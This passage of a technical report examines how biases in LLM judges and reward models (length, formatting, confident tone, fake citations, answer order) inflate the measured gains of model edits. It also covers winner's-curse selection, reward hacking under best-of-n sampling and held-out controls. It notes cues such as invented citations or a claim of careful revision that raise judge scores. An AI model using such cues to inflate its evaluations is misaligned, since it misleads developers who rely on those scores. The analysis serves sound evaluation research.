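There is also reason to expect larger effects when a developer compares an edited model with the original. In JudgeBiasBench, the worse answer has the feature, so the feature has to outweigh a real difference in quality. Two versions of one model often write answers of nearly equal quality, so a slight preference for the feature can decide the verdict.

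### Length, and when it is worth rewarding

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) isolated length in much the same way with a test suite called CALM. They had a language model lengthen the worse of two answers without adding information, then measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. For six judges the figure ranged from 88.4% to 97.7%, compared with at least 97% when they simply repeated the question. GPT-4o's verdicts hardly changed. As the padding grew, some judges favored the padded answer more and others favored it less, so an edit that makes answers wordier can raise scores from one judge and lower them from another.

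Length is the easiest feature for an edit to change. An instruction to answer in detail makes answers longer, and so does weight extrapolation whenever preference training has already made the model wordier. But longer answers often contain more information, and a judge that prefers them for that reason is rewarding quality.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used a regression to separate the effects of length and unique content in 12,249 comparisons in which researchers had chosen between two AI answers to a scientific question. They measured unique content by how little of an answer's meaning also appeared in the other answer. An increase of one standard deviation in unique content raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 4.2 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in length lowered it by 1.2 points, which is statistically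 indistinguishable from no effect.

These readers preferred answers with more content but showed no detectable preference for length itself. The LLM judges rewarded unique content even more than people did, but at least two of the four, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B, also strongly preferred longer answers after the regression accounted for content. Adding an instruction against length bias changed at most 3% of any judge's verdicts.

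A longer answer should be judged by what the added words contain. The extra points belong in $Q$, the part of the gain that comes from better answers, if the edited model explains a step that the baseline answer skips, and they belong to bias if it repeats its conclusion. No automatic measure fully separates these cases. Hou and colleagues' measure would count an invented paragraph as unique content, and even accurate detail is unwelcome to someone who asked a yes-or-no question.

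The effect of shortening answers is similarly ambiguous. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini make one model's Arena-Hard answers as concise as possible, and the model's score fell by 63%. But their prompt also told GPT-4o-mini to remove helpful tips, delete code comments and turn lists into plain text, so the drop may be due to the missing tips as much as the shorter length.

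### Formatting

Headings, bold text and lists are harder to study than length because good layout can help a reader. JudgeBiasBench avoids this problem by adding the attractive layout to the worse answer. A judge that then switches to that answer has given the layout more weight than the difference in quality.

Reward models are especially prone to favoring formatting. Five of the seven that Zhou and colleagues tested reversed their preference on between 35% and 50% of the formatting pairs. Best-of-*n* sampling with one of these models would tend to return the most heavily formatted of the *n* answers.

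### Confidence, agreement and warmth

Activation steering is well suited to changing tone, since a vector for sycophancy or confidence changes how the model addresses the user without giving it new knowledge. In the table, a confident tone flips 6% to 12% of the stronger judges' verdicts, and agreement or flattery flips 8% to 15%. Some specialized judges are far more easily swayed. Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model fine-tuned for evaluation, changed its verdict on 68.4% of the confidence pairs.

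Warmth is a less reliable way to raise a judge's score. When Ye and colleagues rewrote answers in an emotional tone, between 20% and 35% of verdicts changed. This was a much larger effect than padding had, but it mostly hurt the emotional answer. Cheerfulness did the least damage and fear the most. A steering vector that makes a model gush could easily lower its win rate.

Feuer and colleagues rewrote a model's Arena-Hard answers to be sarcastic and rude, and its score fell by 96%. When they instead reversed one important fact in each of the same answers, the score fell by only 13%. The two changes are not equally large, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected one statement. The judge's instructions also asked for a friendly, conversational tone, so part of the penalty for rudeness came from following them. The small penalty for the error is harder to justify,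 since the same instructions asked for factual correctness.

### Citations and signs of authority

Fake citations can sway some LLM judges, and a language model can invent one in a few words. Ye and colleagues added fake citations to the worse answer in each pair. ChatGPT kept its verdict 66.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% when they repeated the question unchanged. The citations had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo, which kept its verdict 84.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% when the question was unchanged. Invented books and quotations changed more verdicts than invented web addresses did.

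Feuer and colleagues tried to exploit this bias. They sorted the Arena-Hard questions into 11 subjects, such as cybersecurity and web development, and collected real references for each from papers, official documentation and tutorials. They then appended the relevant list to every answer. A change to the model's instructions could produce similar reference lists with almost no effort. The added references did not fool the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which can easily recognize a block of loosely related links as padding. They were genuine but generic, whereas Ye and colleagues' fake references seemed to support the particular answer.

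Hou and colleagues' regression suggests that the variety of sources matters more than their number. They measured variety with an index that is 0 if every citation points to the same paper and 2 if four citations point to four different papers. One standard deviation more variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points with human raters and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four LLM judges. More citations lowered the chance by 3.5 points with human raters and by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic-70B. Unlike the human raters, the judges could not open the sources, so they rewarded variety without knowing whether the sources supported the text. These are correlations in existing answers, so an edit that forces a model to cite more papers might not get the same reward.

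Developers sometimes read a judge's explanations to check for this kind of bias. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found that the explanations can be useless for this. They kept both answers fixed and changed only a label giving each answer's supposed author or date. On 100 pairs of explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were reversed. Swapping "expert" and "unknown source" moved the figure by 18 points. Some of the other shifts were only a few verdicts and could be chance. But neither of the two judges mentioned a label in its explanations in any condition, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

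### Position and familiar text

A model edit can't change the order in which a judge sees the answers, but position bias can still look like a gain if the evaluation doesn't control for order. Zheng and colleagues measured this bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that neither answer had a systematic advantage, and asking each judge to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs, favored whichever answer came first in 30%, and favored whichever came second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%.

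Suppose a developer compares an edited model with the original, the two are equally good, and the edited model's answer always comes first. At GPT-4's rates from that test, the edited model would get half of the 65% of comparisons where the verdict is consistent and all of the 30% where the judge favors the first answer, for a win rate of 62.5%. Asking in both orders removes this advantage but produces many ties when the answers are closely matched.

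A judge's preference for text like its own is harder to isolate, because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality. Ye and colleagues instead compared the scores that different models gave the same answers. Qwen2 gave its own answers an average of 7.64, while other models gave them 6.58. Merging in a model from the judge's family, or building a steering vector from answers the judge ranked highly, could make an edited model write more like the judge.

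### Judges with different tastes

The weak spots differ from judge to judge, and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the differences in *JudgeProfile*, published in September. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public collections. Each judge picked an overall winner and also said, in separate questions, which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as correctness, verbosity, empathy and formatting. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the overall choice from the attributes:

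$$\Pr(\text{judge } j \text{ picks A}) = \sigma(b_j + \mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d})$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ lists the 87 comparisons, with 1 where answer A has more of an attribute, −1 where answer B has more, and 0 where neither clearly does. The weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ show how strongly each attribute goes with judge $j$'s choices, $b_j$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability.

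The judges mostly agreed on the attributes of the answers. Among the 19 judges without severe position bias, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For two answers about a home workout, all 19 rated the same one more specific but split 8 to 11 on which was better.

The weights on each attribute differed more between judges than between repeated fits for the same judge. Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights twice, on separate halves of the data, and found a reliability of at least 0.91. The average correlation between different judges was 0.61. In fits where every judge used the same attribute comparisons, Gemma 3 27B had a larger weight on empathy than on correctness, Gemma 4 31B had a larger weight on instruction-following than on correctness, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had its largest positive weight on formatting.

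This is enough to produce a judge-specific gain. If two answers are level on all 87 attributes, and we ignore the constant, each has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose an edit then improves only the formatting of one answer. The Mistral model's weight on formatting is 0.23, so its chance of picking the edited answer rises to $\sigma(0.23)$, or 55.7%. A judge with zero weight on formatting stays at 50%. If the edit had this effect on every prompt, a developer would report a gain of nearly six points with the Mistral model and none with the other judge. The calculation is only illustrative, because formatting tends to come with other attributes and the fitted weights can't fully separate them.

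The judges still weight attributes similarly. The fitted models predicted a judge's choices with 82.2% accuracy using that judge's own weights, and with 79.9% accuracy using the weights of one fixed judge, Qwen3.5-27B. All 19 judges gave correctness a positive weight, which is reassuring, but any weights they share on features that don't improve quality would produce shared judge bias, $S$.

The human and machine labels that developers use as a standard are also inconsistent about what counts as good. Picking the more verbose answer matches the preferred answer 79% of the time in Nectar, a collection labeled by AI, but 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmark criteria. Picking the more concise answer matches 34% of the time in Nectar and 78% in PPE Best-of-K. Some of this difference comes from how each collection paired its answers, but a developer who tuned the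 same edit separately on each could still get a wordier model from Nectar and a terser one from PPE Best-of-K.

### Bias in the judge's activations

In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues examined LLM judges' activations to find out whether biased verdicts are random errors or consistent responses to a feature of the text. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B, which graded answers from 1 to 10. They recorded its activations for an original answer and for a copy with the same facts but an added cue, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. From pairs in which the cue had changed the grade substantially, they computed a direction in the activations for each type of bias.

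They then used the direction to steer the judge. For three unfavorable cues, adding the direction while the judge graded an answer without the cue reproduced the biased grade. Subtracting it for an answer with the cue brought the grade back close to normal. Random vectors of the same size moved the grades at most a tenth as much. The direction for a different bias had an intermediate effect, so the biases seem to partly overlap inside the judge.

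The experiment shows that these directions can control the grade, though the judge may also reach a biased grade in other ways. Because this kind of bias is systematic, someone choosing an edit can't average it away by asking the judge again or adding more prompts, which only reduces $\varepsilon$.

Xu and colleagues also found that unfavorable cues moved grades much more than favorable ones. Across seven judges, unfavorable cues lowered grades by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points, while favorable ones raised them by 0.02 to 0.24, excluding two types of favorable cue that backfired. The largest penalties came from notes about reviewers or the author, which an edit to the answering model cannot remove.

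An edit could make a model add the favorable cues to its answers, but most of them did little to raise the grade. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, a little padding added about 0.16 points and academic citations about 0.02. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered the grade by almost half a point. But a sentence stating that the answer had been carefully revised and professionally refined added about 0.78 points, and one line in a model's instructions could attach that sentence to every answer. It might not raise the grade with a stronger judge, since the favorable cues that Xu and colleagues averaged added only 0.02 points with GPT-4.1.

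## How picking the best-scoring edit inflates its gain

A developer who keeps the top-scoring version tends to pick one that was lucky or that suits the judge's bias, so the winning score is too high on average.

### Luck among equally good versions

In the simplest comparison, the baseline answers are the original model's own. The original then scores exactly 50%, and an edited version's gain is its win rate minus 50. Suppose the edit changes the wording but not the quality, and the judge has no bias, so that each verdict amounts to a coin toss. One toss, worth 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of ½, and the average of $N$ independent tosses has a standard deviation of $½/\sqrt{N}$. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error in percentage points is

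$$100 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 1.76$$

If the edit did nothing, about one run in three would still score more than 1.76 points away from 50. This standard error of 1.76 covers both chance in the selection of prompts and the judge's inconsistency. Ties lower it slightly, to 1.58 if they make up a fifth of the verdicts.

Now suppose the developer tries $k$ equally useless versions and keeps the best. For $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the chance that all of them fall below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^k$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single draw does. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and its mean is

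$$m_k = \int z\; k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve. Numerically, $m_5$ is 1.16 and $m_{50}$ is 2.25. Multiplied by 1.76, these give the average amount by which the winner looks better than it is: about 2 points for the best of five and 4 points for the best of fifty.

| Versions tried | $m_k$ | Inflation, independent luck | Inflation, luck correlated 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
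| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

Testing ten times as many versions less than doubles the inflation. The number of prompts matters more. With 100 prompts instead of 805, the standard error is 5 points, and the best of only five versions looks 5.8 points better than it is.

The last column allows for the fact that all versions normally answer the same prompts. If the original model happened to write a poor answer to one of them, most edited versions will beat it. A prompt like that raises every version's score and has little effect on which one wins. To separate this common luck from the rest, write version $i$'s noise as

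$$e_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,U_i\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error, $C$ is the luck that all versions share, $U_i$ is version $i$'s own luck, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the noise of any two versions. $C$ is the same for every version, so only the $U_i$ affect the choice, and the average inflation becomes $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_k$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it. The correlation may well be higher between neighbouring edit strengths, which often produce nearly the same answers. $C$ remains in the winner's score, but it is as likely to lower that score as to raise it.

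These figures assume that the versions are equally good. If one is ten points better than the rest, it will win regardless of luck, and its score will be about right.

### What a six-point gain predicts

Bias needs a second calculation, because more prompts do not average it away. Write a version's measured gain as

$$g = q + b + e$$

where $q$ is the gain in quality, $b$ is the judge's bias for or against whatever the edit changed, and $e$ is noise. In the terms of the earlier split, $b$ combines the shared judge bias $S$ and the judge-specific part $P_j$. Suppose that across all the versions a developer might try, the three are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. A typical edit then neither helps nor harms.

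The developer sees only $g$ and wants to know $q$. For normal variables, the best prediction of one from another is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. Since $q$ is independent of $b$ and $e$, its covariance with $g$ is just its own variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid g] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; g$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula with bias and noise combined in one term.

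The formula does not depend on the number of versions tried. Because the versions are independent, the losers' scores add no information about the winner's quality once the winner's score is known. Trying more versions makes a high $g$ more likely, but the formula still discounts it by the same proportion.

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for quality, 1.5 for bias and 1.76 for noise, and the winning version shows a gain of 6 points. The variances are 1, 2.25 and 3.10, which add up to 6.35.

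If the same judge scores the edit on fresh prompts, the part of the gain due to luck disappears and the parts due to quality and bias remain, so the predicted gain is 6 × 3.25 / 6.35, or 3.1 points. With a second judge whose bias is equally large and correlates 0.5 with the first judge's, all of the quality part and half of the bias part remain, so the predicted gain is 6 × (1 + 1.125) / 6.35, or 2.0 points. The predicted gain in quality alone is 6 × 1 / 6.35, or 0.9 points.

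A six-point measured gain isn't hard to get under these assumptions. The best-scoring of fifty independent versions would show a gain of 5.7 points on average, even though the average true quality gain across all fifty is zero. The winning version's true gain averages 0.9 points with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so there is a 15% chance that this version is worse than the original.

These inputs are illustrative. The noise figure follows from the number of prompts, but the other two are guesses, and the answer depends a good deal on them.

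| Change to the inputs | Same judge, fresh prompts | Second judge | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Quality varies more (SD 2) | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Bias varies less (SD 0.5) | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Bias varies more (SD 3) | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Four times as many prompts (noise SD 0.88) | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited prompts (no noise) | 6.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| The two judges' biases correlate 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
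| A typical edit improves quality by 2 points | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

With a larger bias, more of the gain holds up on fresh prompts, but less of it comes from quality. With a bias SD of 3, the same judge would still measure 4.6 of the 6 points, but only half a point would come from quality. Testing on separate prompts therefore removes the luck but reveals little about the bias. Even with unlimited prompts, less than a third of the gain would come from quality.

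The last row matters for methods with a good track record. The formula pulls the estimate toward the average gain of comparable edits, so a developer with solid reasons to expect a two-point improvement should discount a six-point result much less than someone trying random changes.

Under the model, a higher score always predicts higher quality, so the winner is still a better choice than a version picked at random. But the developer would be wrong to report the 6 points as the size of the improvement.

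### Reruns and judge changes on Arena-Hard

In October 2026, Yorke published a test of Arena-Hard's judge that indicates how large these errors are on a real benchmark. Yorke used the same answers to version 2.0's hard prompts throughout, from GPT-4.1 mini and the o3-mini baseline, and varied only the judging.

The three unchanged runs of the default GPT-4.1 judge differed from one another by 0.5 to 1.2 points. A developer who ran the judge three times and reported the best run would gain a little over half a point from that alone. But reruns show only part of the noise, because they reuse the same prompts. When Yorke scored a run with Arena-Hard's own method and resampled the prompts, the result was 48.0%, with a 90% interval from 46.3% to 50.3%.

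Changing the judge can have a much larger effect. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points, while replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by only 0.18.

Changing a judge's instructions can matter as much as changing the model. Yorke tested eight sets of instructions, combining two sets of criteria and two output formats, each with or without a line describing the task. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the score by half a point. Asking for only a verdict, without reasoning, lowered it by 4.09 points, mostly because the judge called far more ties. That version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the lack of reasoning may not be the main cause.

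Across the eight sets of judge instructions, the score ranged from 49.4 to 53.9. Someone who chose the instructions after seeing the results could therefore add several points without changing the model, or turn a narrow loss into a narrow win. This is also selection, and readers can't detect it if a paper reports only the final setup.

One prompt in the study had an answer that Yorke could check by running code. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples in the question, and o3-mini's passed all three. In a run from May, the default judge still recorded a decisive win for the failing program. The working program won under the accuracy-first instructions and with both replacement judges. It also won when Yorke repeated the default judge's run in August. This is only one case, but it shows that part of a win rate can come from a judge's mistake.

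The study covers only one pair of models, chosen because they were close to even, and Yorke ran Claude and Gemini only once each, in May, with somewhat different settings. Two replacement judges, one with an effect of 4 points and one with almost none, are too few to establish a typical effect, but they suggest that the bias SD of 1.5 in the worked example is not unreasonably large.

It is also unclear how well the 4 points carry over to a comparison between an edited model and its original. Those two usually write more similar answers than GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini do, which should leave judges less to disagree about. But an edit that won a sweep, unlike GPT-4.1 mini, was chosen partly because the default judge preferred its answers, so its score could drop more under another judge.

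Reported gains are often about this size. *Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) trained a model to grade answers and used it for best-of-32 sampling with WizardLM-13B, an open chat model. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 3.9 points, from 12.03% to 15.90%. At win rates this low, each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so luck in a single comparison is unlikely to explain the gain. Ye and Ng trained their grader without any scores from GPT-4, which makes it less likely that the gain comes only from matching the benchmark judge's preferences. But the Claude substitution moved the Arena-Hard score by at least that much, so another judge needs to confirm the gain before it counts as evidence of better answers.

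The gains described earlier from telling a model to answer in detail are larger and well beyond rerun noise, but a strong bias could also produce gains that large.

### When the true score starts to fall

In the normal model, a higher score always means higher expected quality. But if a developer optimizes hard enough against a real, imperfect scorer, the score can keep rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking, and they have studied it most closely in best-of-*n* sampling, where *n* alone controls the amount of selection.

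The usual measure of how far best-of-*n* moves a model from its normal behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-*n* it has a simple formula. Rank all the answers the model might write by their reward, and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be an answer's position in that ranking. Ordinary sampling makes every $u$ equally likely. The largest of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the answers that best-of-*n* returns:

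$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The divergence is 0.19 for $n = 2$, 1.8 for $n = 16$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. It grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so best-of-*n* is a fairly gentle way to push on a reward model.

Gao and colleagues did the classic experiment in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the true preferences. It labeled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then picked answers with a small model and scored the picks with the large one. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the large model's score followed

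$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the peak comes at $d = 2$, or $n$ of about 150. The team chose the formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it on a run that went up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks.

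They attribute the two parts of the curve to different causes. The small model's score rises faster than the true score from the start because of the shrinkage described in the worked example. Shrinkage alone never lowers the true score, so they attribute the later fall mostly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and strong selection will find answers so long that this is no longer true.

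The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, which has its own faults. But later work found the same pattern when the true score was whether the answer was right. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applied best-of-*n* to the math problems in GSM8K with a public reward model. As $n$ grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K and proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that are out of distribution for the reward model.

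Huang and colleagues also proved how bad it can get. Their bound on the shortfall in true reward, compared with some better way of answering, has two terms:

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\;\varepsilon$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, $C$ measures how rarely the original model writes the answers that the better method would give, and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. The symbol $\lesssim$ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor. As the number of samples increases, the first term shrinks because a good answer becomes more likely, while the second term grows without limit.

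The square root arises because a reward model can have a small average error and still badly overrate a rare answer. Suppose the model writes a certain bad answer once in $n$ tries, and the reward model overrates it by $\delta$. That answer adds only $\delta^2/n$ to the average squared error, so a reward model with a typical error of $\varepsilon$ could overrate it by as much as $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $n = 16$, that is 0.4. Best-of-*n* draws such an answer roughly two times in three and then returns it because of its inflated score. An accuracy test on ordinary answers would barely detect the problem. This is the worst case, and a reward model whose errors are spread evenly would do less harm.

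Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the effect a winner's curse, after the auction bidder who wins by overestimating what the item is worth. They proved that, under certain conditions, the true reward under best-of-*n* changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. In one experiment they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the reward model correct except on the 5% of answers it scored highest, where a higher score meant a worse answer. From about $n = 50$, always taking the top-scoring answer was clearly a mistake. Choosing at random, with tuned odds that favored higher scores, gave about 10% more true reward. The tuning needs some true scores, which a developer with only a judge doesn't have.

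Different scorers also often rank different answers first. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, had public reward models rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts. One pair of reward models put the same answer first on 35.7% of prompts, and another pair on 19.7%, when chance would give 10%. In either pair, a best-of-ten system using one model would usually return a different answer from a system using the other.

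*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported in 2024 that GPT-4 win rates also rise and then fall as preference training moves a model away from its starting point. Building a length correction into the training did not prevent the fall, so excess length was not the only cause.

### Whether a short sweep is safe

Luck adds little to the measured gain when a sweep tries only a few versions. Choosing the best of five edit strengths involves far less selection than choosing from 60,000 samples per prompt, and corresponds to a divergence of only 0.8 by the best-of-*n* formula. On 805 prompts, that choice gains at most about 2 points from noise, and less if all five versions are scored on the same prompts. Steering sweeps are larger. Hundia and colleagues tried 110 versions per behaviour, which would be a real concern with few prompts. Even then, neighbouring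 settings share much of the noise in their scores, so picking the best inflates the gain less than it would with 110 independent versions.

Bias is another matter, because the number of versions does not limit it. Suppose that at strength $s$ an edit changes quality by $2s - s^2$ points, and the judge's bias adds another $2s$. There is no noise at all. A developer tries four strengths:

| Strength | Quality gain | Gain under the judge |
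|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The judge's score is highest at a setting of 2.0, where the whole gain is bias, but the best setting was 1.0. Testing more prompts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice, while a grid that stopped at 1.0 would have avoided it. The upper limit of the grid therefore matters more than the number of settings in it.

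Wang and colleagues found something close to this in a real system. They used a reward model to guide the open model Qwen3-8B as it chose each token, at strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They saw no reward hacking at 0.5. At higher strengths the average reward rose, but GPT-4 preferred the unedited model's answers in more than 60% of comparisons. A developer who tried only these four strengths and chose the one with the highest reward would have picked a version that GPT-4 rated clearly worse than the unedited model. GPT-4 has biases too, so its ratings could be wrong, but a fall that large is hard to dismiss.

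The outer search was tiny, but the edit itself makes many selections. In the study's main experiments, the reward model helps choose among ten candidate tokens at every step, so a 128-token answer involves 128 choices. Raising the strength increases the reward model's influence on each choice. When Wang and colleagues capped the reward for each token at a low value, the average reward was lower, but the reward hacking disappeared at every strength they tried.

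Weight extrapolation and steering do not choose among tokens in this way, but their directions often already favour what a scorer rates highly, so even a small step can add bias. Gao and colleagues make the related point that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. An edit can add bias even without a search, as a single instruction to answer in detail may do.

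Testing a few edit strengths and keeping the best-scoring one is reasonably safe when they all stay close to the original model and the direction of the edit depends little on the judge or related models. It is least safe when the score is still rising at the strongest setting, because the judge's score alone can't show whether quality is rising too.

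## Held-out tests and simple controls

A developer can run several simple checks on an edit before bringing in a second judge or human raters. Papers from October and November 2026 report such checks on edits made without training. In the most instructive case, a gain of about 40 points was real but came almost entirely from a switch in the model's settings.

### One set of prompts to choose, another to report

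The developer splits the prompts before trying any version of the edit, tunes the edit on one part, and runs only the chosen version on the rest. The score on the held-out prompts is not inflated by having picked the version that happened to score best, but it is still affected by the judge's bias.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, used such a split for an edit that makes models less willing to lie on request. They ran each model on 25 simple questions, once with an instruction to answer falsely and once with an instruction to answer truthfully, and recorded how active each input channel of every weight matrix was. Each weight $W_{ij}$ then got a score:

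$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\left[v\,\bar{n}^{F}_j - (1-v)\,\bar{n}^{T}_j\right]$$

Here $\bar{n}^{F}_j$ and $\bar{n}^{T}_j$ are the average activity of channel $j$ under the instructions to lie and to be truthful, and $v$ is 0.27. A weight scores above zero only if its channel is more than 2.7 times as active under the instruction to lie as under the instruction to be truthful. The edit multiplies the top-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix by $1 + \alpha$, so $\alpha = -1$ deletes them. Five sets of prompts and six strengths give 30 versions per model.

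The team split two benchmarks of instructed lying into a validation half and a test half. On the validation half, an edited model had to pass three usability checks before its honesty score counted. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had to stay under 1.15 times the original's. Its honesty could not fall by 5 points or more when the prompt asked for honesty. When the prompt asked for a lie, its honesty could not fall by that much on either true statements or false ones. This last check catches edits that merely make the model say "true" more often. The team then ran the most honest version that passed on the test half. On the main benchmark, it beat the strongest alternative method by 6.2 points on average. The lead was clear on three of the five models and within noise on the other two.

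The separation was imperfect because the team widened the range of settings after the test runs. On the validation half, Llama 3.1 8B had an honest rate of 93% with the hand-written prompts and 84% to 90% with three random draws of 25 prompts. The team had selected the hand-written set on that same half, so some of its lead may be due to chance.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, built a held-out test into the editing process. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model access to its own weights through a Python session, blocked all training, and let it try edits on practice math problems. Before the model could submit an edit, their software tested the edit once on 256 reserved problems that the session could not read or use. The model then either submitted the edit or withdrew it.

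It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. In three of those, it had kept no edit after its own tests, and in the other two it dropped an edit that had gained only 0.2 points on the reserved problems, with a standard error of 1.2. The three submitted edits went to a final test on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each.

| Session | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on new problems (95% interval) |
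|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | 6.6 | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 8 | 2.5 | 6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

Scores on the reserved problems were good enough to filter out useless edits but ranked the good ones badly. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same score on these problems but finished six points apart on the final test. The reserved set was small, and its answers were cut off at 4,096 tokens while the final test allowed 16,384, so it also measured something slightly different.

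The headline figure of 6.6 points is the best of three held-out results. With a standard error of about 0.8 points, the best of three equally good edits would look about 0.7 points better than it is, which makes little difference here. Readers can correct for this only because Fan and colleagues reported all eight sessions.

In earlier sessions, gains on practice problems poorly predicted gains on other problems. One edit helped on ten problems the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty. Another gained 7.3 points on practice problems and 1.1 on new ones, although the longer token limit may explain part of the difference.

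### The same prompts and seeds

The original and edited models should answer the same prompts, and if they sample their answers at random, they should use the same random seeds. For $m$ problems with $n$ answers each, Fan and colleagues calculate

$$d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g^{1}_{ij} - g^{0}_{ij}\right), \qquad \hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \hat{\delta})^2}{m(m-1)}}$$

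where $g^{1}_{ij}$ is 1 if the edited model's $j$-th answer to problem $i$ is right and 0 if not, and $g^{0}_{ij}$ is the same for the original. The gain is $\hat{\delta}$. A problem that both models always solve, or always miss, contributes nothing to it.

In session 8, 439 answers were right only with the edit and 182 only without it. The difference of 257, out of 3,920 answers, is the 6.6-point gain. If the two models had answered separate sets of 490 problems, chance differences between the sets could have raised the standard error to as much as 3.1 points. Session 2's gain of 4.0 points would then have been hard to tell from noise.

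The formula averages the eight answers to each problem before it calculates the spread, because those answers tend to be right or wrong together. Treating all 3,920 answers as independent would give a standard error of about 0.6 instead of 0.8.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew 2,000 new samples from the test items, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the lead over the other method on each one. The interval is the middle 95% of those leads. This method works equally well for a judge's verdicts.

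### A win in both answer orders

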